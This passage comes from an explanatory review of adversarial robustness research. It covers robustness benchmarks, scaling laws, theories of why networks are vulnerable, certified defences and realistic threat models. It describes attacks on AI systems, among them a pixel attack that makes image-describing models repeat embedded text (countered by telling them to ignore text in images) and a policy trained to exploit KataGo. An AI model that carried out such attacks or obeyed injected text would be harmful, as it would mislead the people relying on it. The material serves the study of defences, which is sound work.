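Bartoldson and colleagues raised the figure to 73.71% with a network of more than 316 million parameters, trained on 300 million different synthetic images mixed with real ones. The record in *VanillaBench* is 75.28%, set by a network of the same design with a step added after training. The step, described in *MeanSparse* (2024), replaces small variations around a feature's average value with the average itself. It is flat over part of its range, so its gradient there is zero, as with rounding. The last 1.6 points therefore depend more than the earlier gains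 on whether AutoAttack remains effective when this step is added.

No network in this category of *VanillaBench* dates from after 2024, so the record was about two years old. On ImageNet, where the usual budget is 4/255, the 30 networks listed average 46.7% robust accuracy. A figure caption gives the ImageNet maximum as 64%, but this is unreliable because the neighbouring caption also gives 64% for CIFAR-10, where the text reports 75.28%.

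### The loss of ordinary accuracy

*VanillaBench* compares 186 adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones:

| Test set and budget | Networks | Average robust accuracy | Average accuracy on unaltered images | Points below the best ordinary network | Points below an ordinary network of the same or a similar design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 53.4% | 87.5% | 12.0 | 7.6 |
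| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 76.4% | 91.8% | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 32.1% | 66.6% | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 46.7% | 73.1% | 17.9 | 8.5 |

The last column is the fairer measure of the accuracy lost to adversarial training, because the best ordinary network may have a better design. About half of the comparisons in that column use a related design instead of the same one. With exact matches only, the loss on CIFAR-100 is 14.0 points. The ImageNet figure is probably too low, because the comparison uses the ordinary networks as originally published instead of later versions with improved training.

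The best robust networks lose less accuracy on unaltered images, but the loss still matters. The record-holding robust network on CIFAR-10 classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary network, so it makes about thirteen times as many errors on them. If all errors are equally harmful and the ordinary network fails on every attacked image, the robust one makes fewer errors overall only when attackers alter more than about 7% of the inputs. That would be a high share for a photo library but perhaps a low one for a filter that people constantly try to evade.

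### Other norms and larger budgets

Training against one set of changes doesn't necessarily protect against another. The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 threat models, for example, each allow changes that the other forbids. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. An attacker who can change each of them by the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 can make a change with an ℓ2 size of up to 1.74, more than three times the usual ℓ2 limit of 0.5. An attacker with that ℓ2 limit can change a single value by 0.5, about 16 times the ℓ∞ limit.

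Mądry and colleagues trained their digit classifier against ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. It was at least as accurate at smaller budgets, but its accuracy dropped sharply just above 0.3. They also reported good accuracy against ℓ2 changes as large as 4.5, which can confuse even a person, when they attacked with projected gradient descent. But Square Attack later fooled the classifier on almost every digit with an ℓ2 budget of only 2.5. The classifier mostly withstood ℓ∞ attacks, even though changing every pixel by 0.3 gives a total ℓ2 size of 8.4.

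The same limitation appears with changes that people can easily see. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) trained networks on photographs overlaid with coloured geometric patterns. The networks learned to handle new arrangements of the shapes, but not new colours.

### What more data and computation buy

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether CIFAR-10 robustness was simply a matter of scale. They adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, and fitted the results with

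loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E is the loss that remains however large both become. Better synthetic images lower both B and E.

The fit showed that earlier developers had used networks too large for their datasets. With about the same training computation as the previous record holder, a network less than a third of its size reached 71.59% robust accuracy, about one point higher. Further gains require far more computation, though, and the formula predicts a ceiling near 90% even with unlimited images as good as real ones. Matching human performance would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, hundreds of millions of times more than the study's best network needed. That would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the GPUs then used for training large models.

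To see why a ceiling might exist, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the 2,629 altered test images that their best network had got wrong. If people would have classified all the other images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%. The researchers judged 727 of the altered images invalid because they no longer showed the labelled object clearly or looked like something else. Excluding these raises the network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate from 90.46% to 96.46%.

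So some of the missing accuracy comes from the test, which assumes that a change of 8/255 never alters what a small picture shows. The close agreement between the two estimates near 90% is weaker evidence than it seems, because the formula extrapolates far beyond any network the researchers trained, and the people were three members of the research team looking at images designed to fool one particular network. But ambiguous pictures don't explain most of that network's failures, since most of its errors were on images that the three people judged valid.

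Zimmerli and colleagues studied how scale affects robustness without adversarial training. They tested 36 image models, whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images, on visible changes such as coloured masks, added objects and unusual artistic styles. A tenfold increase in data lowered the attack success rate by only about 3.2 points on average, so going from the smallest dataset to the largest would lower it by about 13. A tenfold increase in model size lowered it by 13.4 points, but the larger models also tended to have more data. The most robust model, with an attack success rate of 10.3%, was trained on a carefully selected dataset less than a hundredth the size of those used for the next most robust models. Because the attacks did not use gradients, these results are only weak evidence about worst-case changes within a small budget.

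Another option is to use more computation when the model answers. In *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) told models that describe images to ignore any text in a picture, while an attacker altered the pixels to make them repeat that text. For a model with extensive adversarial training, the instruction raised the attacker's loss after 300 steps from 12.4 to 21.1, leaving the attack much further from success. The loss hardly changed for a model with less of this training, and the attack still succeeded against a model with none. In further experiments, extra computation at test time also mainly helped models that were already fairly robust. It therefore seems to supplement adversarial training rather than replace it.

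### Non-robust features

The ceiling in these experiments is an estimate for current methods. Whether a better method could exceed it depends on why networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples.

Ilyas and others (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that networks rely on "non-robust features", which are patterns that predict the label but that a small change to the input can reverse. An example might be a faint texture that people don't notice but that is more common in photographs of dogs than of cats.

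In the best-known experiment from "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features", researchers chose a wrong label for each image in an ordinary dataset, then altered the image slightly until a trained network returned that label. They saved the altered images under the wrong labels, so a picture that still looked like a cat might be labelled a dog. They then trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled ones. It classified them far better than chance. It couldn't have learned this from the visible objects, because those didn't match the training labels. The small changes must therefore have contained patterns that also predict the label in ordinary photographs.

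If this is right, adversarial training has to make a network stop using useful information, which should reduce its ordinary accuracy somewhat. The figures in *VanillaBench* fit that prediction, but they would also fit if robust classification needed larger networks or more data. The experiment shows that some adversarial changes contain predictive patterns, but it doesn't show that all of them do, or how a network represents these patterns internally.

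### Superposition

A network stores what it has detected in an image as a list of numbers, one for each unit in a layer. Researchers often call each thing it detects, such as fur or a wheel, a feature, and treat it as a direction in the space of such lists. A layer of 20 units has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another. Superposition means storing more features than there are units by letting their directions overlap. This usually does little harm, because few features are present in any one image.

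Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that an attacker can make the overlaps matter. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, with each direction scaled to length 1, the network's reading of feature j is

aⱼ + Σ over i ≠ j of aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ).

The sum is interference from the other features. Suppose 100 unrelated features each overlap with the "dog" direction by 0.05, and the attacker raises each of them by 0.1. Each adds 0.005 to the reading for "dog", but together they add 0.5. A network can learn to ignore small amounts of interference, but not a total this large.

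Gorton and Lewis trained 30 small models to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. The more rarely each feature occurred, the more features the models packed in and the more vulnerable they became to adversarial examples, apart from a dip where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced both the vulnerability and the number of features per unit.

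The evidence from real networks is less direct, because nobody can measure their superposition exactly. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders, models that reconstruct a network's activity from a few features at a time, on ImageNet networks with different levels of robustness. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of the more robust networks more accurately. Less superposition in those networks would explain this, and Gorton and Lewis could think of no other explanation. But a network's activity might also be easier to reconstruct if the network keeps less information about its input, regardless of how much superposition it has.

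They also explain the result of Ilyas and others differently. In their account, an adversarial change activates a mixture of features that are useful elsewhere, so a network trained on such changes learns something about ordinary images. The experiment is therefore consistent with both explanations, but the two explanations suggest different limits. If vulnerability comes from crowding, a larger network could be robust without giving up as much useful information. Very small networks fail under adversarial training, which fits this explanation but would also fit any account in which robust decision boundaries are more complicated.

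*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) derived the best attack on a small linear model with more classes than internal dimensions. Projected gradient descent found almost the same changes, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. This match is weaker evidence for superposition than it looks, because in any linear model both the best ℓ2 change towards a given label and projected gradient descent follow the gradient, whether or not the features overlap.

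Their result on transfer is more informative. The success rate of transferred attacks rose from 5% to 98% as the arrangement of features became more similar across models. They also found the predicted patterns in image classifiers with a deliberately narrow layer near the output. They conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but isn't necessary for it. The linear classifier that told 3s from 7s supports the claim that it isn't necessary, since that classifier had no internal layer in which to pack features and still failed on 99% of altered digits.

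In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tried to join the two explanations. He suggests that adversarial training makes a model drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to pack. In his test, a small model had to reconstruct 30 strong features, representing robust ones, and 70 weak features, representing non-robust ones. Adversarial training made the model drop exactly the 70 weak features at every setting, including settings where ordinary training dropped none.

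However, the set-up nearly guarantees this result. The strong features were 30 times larger than the weak ones, and the attacker's budget was a tenth of the average size of the whole input, or roughly five times the largest value a weak feature could take. The attack could therefore easily drown out the weak features. The model also had no labels to predict, whereas the features that Ilyas and others describe matter because they help with classification.

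### A rival explanation from geometry

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) examines the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to a class. The more dimensions this set fills, the closer any other image is likely to be to it. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, images in this set varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while photographs of a single class varied in only about 10 by the same measure. Most images sampled from the network's set look like random noise to a person.

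Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had sets with fewer dimensions, but even the most robust averaged about 250 dimensions. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, some sampled images looked like a horse, a dog or a deer, but only for the classes whose sets had the fewest dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that adversarial training will not solve the problem until these sets are about as small as the human ones.

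Two features of the measurements weaken this conclusion. An image counted as confidently classified if the network gave the class a probability above 0.9. Ordinary networks often exceed that on test images, but robust ones usually give the correct label a probability of only 0.6 to 0.7. The same threshold therefore selects a more extreme set of images from a robust network, which could account for some of the drop in dimensions. The comparison with people is also uneven, because a photograph of a cat still looks like a cat with faint noise added, so the set of images people would call a cat is larger than a collection of clean photographs. A more direct test would train networks to have smaller sets, which none of the 18 networks were trained to do, and then measure their robustness.

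## What can be proved about a model's robustness?

The 75% robust accuracy of the best CIFAR-10 network is only an upper limit on its true robust accuracy. Certificates provide a lower limit. A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated set alters the model's prediction for a particular input. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate.

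A failed attack proves much less. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) attacked a picture of an 8 with 200 steps of projected gradient descent and 10 restarts, at a perturbation budget of 0.1. The network still classified it as an 8. An exhaustive search then found a change within the same budget that made the network classify it as a 2.

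Exact methods, also called complete methods, determine whether an adversarial example exists within the set of allowed inputs. Conservative methods either prove that none exists or give no answer, sometimes even when the model is robust, so a failed proof from a conservative method doesn't show that the model is vulnerable. If a conservative method certifies 60% of the test images and the best attack leaves 70% correctly classified, the true robust accuracy is between 60% and 70%.

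### Interval bounds

The simplest conservative method, interval bound propagation, computes the lowest and highest value that each unit in a network could take. At a layer with weights W and offsets b, it takes the midpoint μ and half-width r of each incoming range and computes

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r,

where |W| contains the weights without their minus signs. Many networks then apply a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so the method does the same to both ends of each range.

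Suppose an input has two values, 0.6 and 0.4, and the attacker may change each by up to 0.1. The network has two hidden ReLU units, and its output is the correct label's score minus the other label's.

| Quantity | Midpoint and half-width | Interval bound | True range |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.6 ± 0.1 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| x₂ | 0.4 ± 0.1 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| h₁ = x₁ + x₂ | 1.0 ± 0.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
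| h₂ = x₁ − x₂ | 0.2 ± 0.2 | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.4 |
| Lead = h₁ − h₂ − 0.5 | 0.3 ± 0.4 | −0.1 to 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.5 |

The lead never falls below 0.1, so no allowed change to the input changes the network's answer. But the interval bound is −0.1, so the method can't certify the input. The bound is too low because the method combines the lowest h₁, which requires a low x₁, with the highest h₂, which requires a high x₁.

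The bounds loosen with depth because this happens at every layer. If a network repeated the hidden layer above and ReLU changed nothing, the computed ranges would be twice as wide as the true ones after two layers and 1,024 times as wide after twenty.

Gowal and colleagues dealt with this by training networks to have tight bounds. They computed a worst-case set of logits ẑ, with the correct label at its lower bound and every other label at its upper bound, and minimised

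κ · ℓ(z, y) + (1 − κ) · ℓ(ẑ, y),

where ℓ is the usual loss and z the ordinary logits. They started with κ = 1 and no perturbation, then gradually lowered κ to ½ and increased the budget. Computing the bounds takes about as much work as classifying the image twice, far less than a multi-step attack. However, *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019) points out that the results are sensitive to this schedule and that finding a good one for a new dataset can take extensive experiments.

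Gowal and colleagues raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 21.8% to 32.0% at a perturbation budget of 8/255. A year earlier, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network had kept 45.8% accuracy under attack at the same budget, but without a proof that it would hold against every attack within that budget.

### Exact verification and convex relaxation

Gowal and colleagues trained with interval bounds but measured certified accuracy with an exact solver. Such a solver has to consider both the on and off states of every ReLU whose input range includes both negative and positive numbers. With 30 such units there are more than a billion combinations, and in the worst case the solver has to check them all. They allowed ten minutes per image. If the solver didn't finish, they tried a faster, conservative method, and counted the image as a failure if that couldn't prove it robust either.

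Convex relaxation is a compromise between exact verification and interval bounds. It tracks how units depend on one another and encloses each uncertain ReLU in a region with straight sides. In the small network above, it would account for x₁ cancelling out of h₁ − h₂, and so would certify the input. Some looseness remains in other networks. For example, if a ReLU's input lies between −1 and 1, the smallest such region allows an output of up to 0.5 when the input is 0, although the true output is 0.

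Branch-and-bound verifiers split uncertain units into separate cases and relax each case, stopping once the bounds are good enough. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes one whose certified accuracy on two CIFAR-10 networks was more than three times that of two rival verifiers. All three verifiers checked the same networks, so the rivals' low figures were mostly due to loose proofs. Even so, verifiers are not keeping up with networks trained for certification. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) calls complete verification a major computational bottleneck, and includes CIFAR-10 test problems at perturbation sizes of 2/255 and 8/255 partly because a leading verifier could not solve some of them.

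### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoided analysing the network altogether. They took an ordinary classifier f, the base classifier, and built a smoothed classifier g from it. To classify an image x, g adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of it, gives each copy to f, and returns the label with the most votes. In symbols,

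g(x) = the label c for which P( f(x + noise) = c ) is largest,

where the noise in each value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Earlier work had proposed smoothing and proved weaker guarantees for it.

Let p_A be the probability of the top label and p_B that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g returns the same label for every image within an ℓ2 distance of

R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

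Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the centre, that has a share p of the area under the curve to its left. If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, then Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so R is about 0.25 × 4.65, or 1.16.

The proof treats the noisy copies as a cloud around the image. If an attacker moves the image by δ, the cloud moves the same distance, but much of it still overlaps the old one. The question is how many votes the top label could lose. Cohen and colleagues showed that the worst possible base classifier has a flat decision boundary at right angles to δ, with the top label on the side the attacker is moving away from. After the move, the top label still has a probability of at least

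Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ ).

In the example, this is 91% after a move of 0.5 and 63% after a move of 1.0. It reaches 50% at 1.16, where the label could lose its majority. The noise on a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 size of about 28, which is much larger than the attacker's change.

The formula holds for any base classifier, however large or complicated. It is also tight, meaning that nobody can prove a larger radius from p_A and p_B alone. But a smoothed classifier may be far more robust than its certificate indicates. Cohen and colleagues constructed one that gives the same label everywhere, although the formula certifies only an arbitrarily small radius at one input.

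### Why the example does not cover 8/255

Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 size of √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. This is larger than the certified radius of 1.16, so the certificate doesn't cover all of the standard ℓ∞ budget, and an adversarial example may still exist within it. If every value changes by the same amount, the certificate covers a change of only about 5 of the 255 brightness steps. It does cover changing a single value from 0 to 1, which the ℓ∞ budget doesn't allow.

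With the same noise, p_A would have to be about 0.99975 to certify a radius of 1.74, which is needed to cover the whole ℓ∞ budget. More noise would also enlarge the radius if the votes stayed the same, but in practice the base classifier makes more mistakes on noisier images. In Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, at most 14% of images had both a correct label and a certified radius of at least 1.5 at any noise level, so at most 14% could have reached 1.74.

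### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it as follows:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Classify another 100,000 noisy copies and count the votes for that label.
3. Compute a lower bound on p_A that is correct with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the bound is above ½, return the label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A), using the bound for p_A. Otherwise give no answer.

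Step 4 assumes that all the remaining votes go to the runner-up, which is the worst case and simplifies the formula. If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies vote for the candidate, the allowance for sampling error reduces the radius in the example from 1.163 to about 1.145. Even a unanimous vote can't certify a radius larger than about 3.8σ with this many samples. Unlike a certificate from interval bounds, each of these certificates has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

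The sampling takes a lot of computation. A certificate took 15 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet, and *RRISE* (2026) puts the time for 50,000 ImageNet images at more than 1,500 GPU-hours. A prediction without a certificate needs far fewer samples. With 100 copies, it took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet, but the procedure gave no answer for 12% of the images. Cohen and colleagues warn that an attacker could force this inside the certified radius by making the vote nearly even. A defender who needs an answer every time therefore has less protection than the certificate suggests.

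### Cleaning the image before the vote

An ordinary classifier does badly on noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on images with added noise. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) instead placed a specially trained noise remover in front of an existing classifier. The certificate remains valid because the noise remover and the classifier together serve as f in the formula.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the special noise remover with an off-the-shelf diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to remove Gaussian noise. With no further training, they certified 71% accuracy on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, 14 points above the previous best. The method uses the diffusion model at the stage whose noise level matches σ and removes all the noise in one step, because many small steps would take longer and accumulate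 errors.

One-step cleaning also leaves errors, and the cleaned images can differ from those the classifier was trained on. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, searched for noise that led to especially harmful cleaning errors and trained the classifier on the resulting images. This is adversarial training, except that the search adjusts the noise added before cleaning rather than an attacker's change to the image. The search affects only training, so the certificates don't depend on whether it finds the worst case.

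### Certified accuracy from 2019 to 2026

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) provides deterministic certificates, which need no random samples. It limits a network's Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit of change in the input. If the correct label leads by 0.6 and the lead can change by at most 2 per unit of ℓ2 distance, no input change smaller than 0.3 can alter the prediction. Multiplying the layers' constants usually gives a very loose limit, so *LipNeXt* uses weight matrices that preserve distances exactly.

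The results below all use ℓ2 radii.

| Source | Test set and settings | Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | CIFAR-10, all test images, 100,000 samples each | 0.5 | 43% | 66% |
| | | 1.0 | 22% | 66% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | CIFAR-10, 500 images, 10,000 samples each | 0.5 | 62.8% | 75.2% |
| | | 1.0 | 46.6% | 75.2% |
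| Hu and colleagues, 2026 | CIFAR-10, 512 million parameters, extra synthetic training images | 0.14 | 81.7% | 92.7% |
| | | 0.42 | 55.8% | 92.7% |
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | ImageNet, 500 images, 100,000 samples each | 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| | | 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | ImageNet, 100 images, 10,000 samples each | 0.5 | 74% | 79% |
| | | 1.0 | 64% | 79% |
| Hu and colleagues, 2026 | ImageNet, 2 billion parameters | 1.0 | 22.4% | 41.0% |

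Certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0 has more than doubled on CIFAR-10 since 2019, but the latest gains are less certain than they appear in the table. On ImageNet at 0.5, Hedayatnia and colleagues beat the fine-tuned version of Carlini and colleagues' method by six images out of 100. On CIFAR-10 at 0.5, they list a 2019 method with slightly higher certified accuracy than their own, 63.4%, so they improve on earlier CIFAR-10 results only at larger radii.

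On ImageNet at a radius of 1.0, smoothing's 2019 result is still far ahead of the Lipschitz method's 2026 result. But the Lipschitz network is much more accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, so it is more attractive if attacks are small or rare. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) acknowledges that smoothing still certifies only small changes and reduces ordinary accuracy.

Certified accuracy is also lower than the robust accuracy measured with attacks. The 20 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks that *VanillaBench* lists for an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 average 76.4% robust accuracy, compared with about 63% for the best certified results in Hedayatnia and colleagues' comparison. Some of the gap may be errors that the attacks missed, but loose proofs and the accuracy lost to noise could also explain much of it.

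### Does a certificate provide security?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". One reason is that a certificate shows a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. A classifier that calls every image a cat would get a certificate for every image. An image that an attacker has already altered can also have a certificate, so a defender can't use certificates to tell clean images from attacked ones.

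This is true, but it matters less if the attacker stays within the certified radius. Suppose an attacker moves an image by 0.5, and the defender receives an image with a certified radius of 0.8. The original lies within that radius, so the model gives it the same label. If that label is wrong, the model was already wrong about the original and the attack made no difference. The objection is much stronger when the defender doesn't know how far the attacker can move an image.

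Cullen and colleagues also worry that attackers can use certificates to rule out places to search, and recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. Keeping them secret offers little protection against a white-box attacker, who can compute the same certificates. A valid certificate also guarantees that there is no adversarial example inside its radius, however much an attacker learns from it.

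They worry most that people will read "certified" as "secure". Most certificates cover only changes of limited size to the input, so they don't cover stolen models or backdoors, and standard ones are unlikely to cover a rotated image. A company that relied on certificates might neglect its other defences.

*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) replies that resistance to small changes is a minimal requirement for models in security-critical uses, and that certification ends the cycle of defences being proposed and then broken. The second claim is right for the inputs and perturbations the certificate covers. Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they re-tested, but no later attack can invalidate a correct proof about an unchanged model, because the proof doesn't depend on the evaluator's skill at attacking.

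The claim about a minimal requirement depends on whether real attackers make small changes. The certified radii are small even compared with ordinary photo edits. Brightening every value in a CIFAR-10 image by a tenth of the full range changes the image by about 5.5 in ℓ2 distance, almost five times the radius in the worked example.

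## Do small perturbations describe what real attackers do?

In most documented cases, attackers don't limit themselves to small changes, and there is little sign that they use gradients. Gilmer and colleagues made the first point in 2018. They found that well over fifty papers on defences used much the same rules, under which the attacker receives a random input and may change it by up to ε under some norm. Many of these papers cited security as their motive, so Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to follow such rules. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) similarly found it unclear how this threat model applies to deployed systems.

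### Five kinds of attacker freedom

Gilmer and colleagues classified attackers by what they can submit:

| Kind of freedom | What the attacker may submit | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input with a change that no human can detect | No compelling case found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input with any change that keeps its content | Illegal stream of a pay-per-view boxing match |
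| Non-suspicious input | Anything that seems genuine to a human | A banned visitor in disguise, passing face-recognition cameras and guards |
| Content-constrained input | Anything with the required content or function | Spam and malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

Many real attackers don't have to keep their changes small. A pirate streaming a boxing match has to get it past software that compares it with the original broadcast, but the viewers want the pirate to succeed and will tolerate a cropped picture, an added border or a recording of a television screen. Spammers and malware authors have more freedom, because they can create something new instead of altering a given input. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone can show its camera anything, and hackers have reported getting past the face recognition on an iPhone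 X.

In the hypothetical disguise case, the guards don't know the banned visitors' faces and only watch for suspicious behaviour. A visitor can therefore look like anyone, and it doesn't matter how much the disguise differs from their own face.

Attackers may not need small perturbations to fool a voice assistant. Researchers have fooled speech-recognition software with recordings 99% similar to the originals, and a television advertisement could carry a hidden command to unlock a door. But hiding the command matters only if someone is listening and the device doesn't confirm it aloud. Even then, a brief burst of noise might arouse no more suspicion than a slightly altered recording.

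Subtlety helps many attackers because they can deny what they did or repeat it for longer before anyone notices. But if a defence stops only undetectable changes, they can still make a more visible change or start from a different input. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a case may still emerge in which the altered input must be indistinguishable from the original.

### What a norm leaves out

Suppose a black image contains a white bar two pixels wide and 20 pixels tall. Moving the bar one pixel to the right turns 20 pixels black and another 20 white. Erasing the bar turns 40 pixels black. Each change has an ℓ0 and ℓ1 size of 40, an ℓ2 size of about 6.3 and an ℓ∞ size of 1. A person would hardly notice the first change but would easily notice the second.

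A larger perturbation budget doesn't solve this problem. Any budget large enough to let the attacker move the bar also lets the attacker erase it, which may change the correct label. What people notice also depends on how long they look and whether they have a reason to search for differences, and no norm measures either.

Gilmer and colleagues tested the digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3. They let the attacker change the background freely, but not any pixel within two steps of a bright part of the digit. The digits remained readable, but accuracy fell to 0%. In another test, they drew a line across the image at a random angle. This attack required no knowledge of the model or its training data, and it took a median of six queries to find an error.

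The background changes were so large that a norm limit wide enough to include them would also have included pictures of other digits. No classifier can give the same label to every image within such a limit and still tell the digits apart. Better defences against small perturbations are therefore unlikely to stop this attack.

### Malware and Go: rules instead of distances

A malware author can change a program in any way that keeps it working and still delivers the attack. This constraint has little to do with the distance between the original program and the changed one. Changing one byte can stop a program from running, while encrypting the malicious code changes most of that code's bytes but not what it does once decrypted. Malware authors already encrypt their code this way and randomise the decryption routine so that copies look different.

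Some malware defences assume that the attacker starts from a random malicious file and changes only a few of the features the detector measures. Gilmer and colleagues find this implausible, because malware authors care about those features only when changing them helps. An imperfect detector can still be useful if the features are hard to change, or if its owner uses it only to catch known malware from unsophisticated attackers.

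Attackers trying to evade network intrusion detectors face similar constraints. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) notes that the features of network traffic depend heavily on one another, so an attacker can't change each one independently. For example, adding packets to a connection also changes its total size and usually its duration. A gradient step that ignores these dependencies may produce feature values that no real traffic could have.

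In the board game Go, an attacker may make any legal move, and there is no original game to stay close to. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained to exploit KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The trained program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings where KataGo plays better than any human.

The attacking program won by exploiting a weakness in KataGo, not by playing Go well. In its best-known strategy, it gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo doesn't respond to the danger until it is too late to save the ring. Human experts learned the strategy and, without a computer's help, used it to beat top Go programs.

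*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) tested three defences, including repeated rounds of adversarial training. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three. As with defences for image classifiers, resistance to an old attack was weak evidence of resistance to a new one. The Go results also show that a system can perform extremely well against ordinary opponents and still make errors that an attacker can reliably exploit without any perturbation.

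### The stop sign

The stop sign is perhaps the most common example in papers that present small perturbations as a danger. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The target classifier returned the wrong label they had chosen in 100% of the laboratory images and in 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving car. In one attack, it read a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign. They optimised the stickers over a range of views, as in expectation over transformation, so that the attack would work from different distances and angles.

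The stickers are easy to see, so they are hardly a small perturbation except under ℓ0, which counts only the number of changed pixels. Gilmer and colleagues also ask why anyone who wanted to cause a crash would use stickers. Knocking the sign over or covering it with a bag requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Signs also fall over in the wind, so makers of self-driving cars have to plan for missing ones anyway.

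This argument is convincing if the attacker wants to cause any crash. It is weaker if the attacker wants only automated cars to miss the sign, because human drivers would soon report a missing sign but might take stickers for vandalism. A car that can cope with a missing sign may still be misled by a false speed limit. But an attacker doesn't need an optimised pattern for that either, since an ordinary printed sign, or even a T-shirt showing a speed limit, might work.

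Attacks that succeed on a research model may fail on a real car. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system, the sign recognition in a car. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published attacks on four car models from popular brands. They created the attack patterns on public surrogate models and tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs from the cars. Of 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and surrogate, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

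Poor reproductions of the attacks don't seem to explain the difference. Wang and colleagues' versions of three attacks succeeded 60.5% to 98.7% of the time when tested with the same models and distances as in the original papers. Some attacks still worked every time against particular functions of a car.

Wang and colleagues think one major reason is that the cars store detected signs in memory. Once a car has detected a sign, it keeps the sign's type and position until it no longer needs to react, for example because it has passed the sign. An attacker who wants to hide a sign therefore has to succeed every time the car might detect it. Suppose there are 20 such moments and an attack has an independent 90% chance of hiding the sign at each. It succeeds at all 20 only about 12% of the time. An attacker who wants the car to detect a false sign needs to succeed only once, so even a 10% chance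 at each moment gives an overall chance of about 88%.

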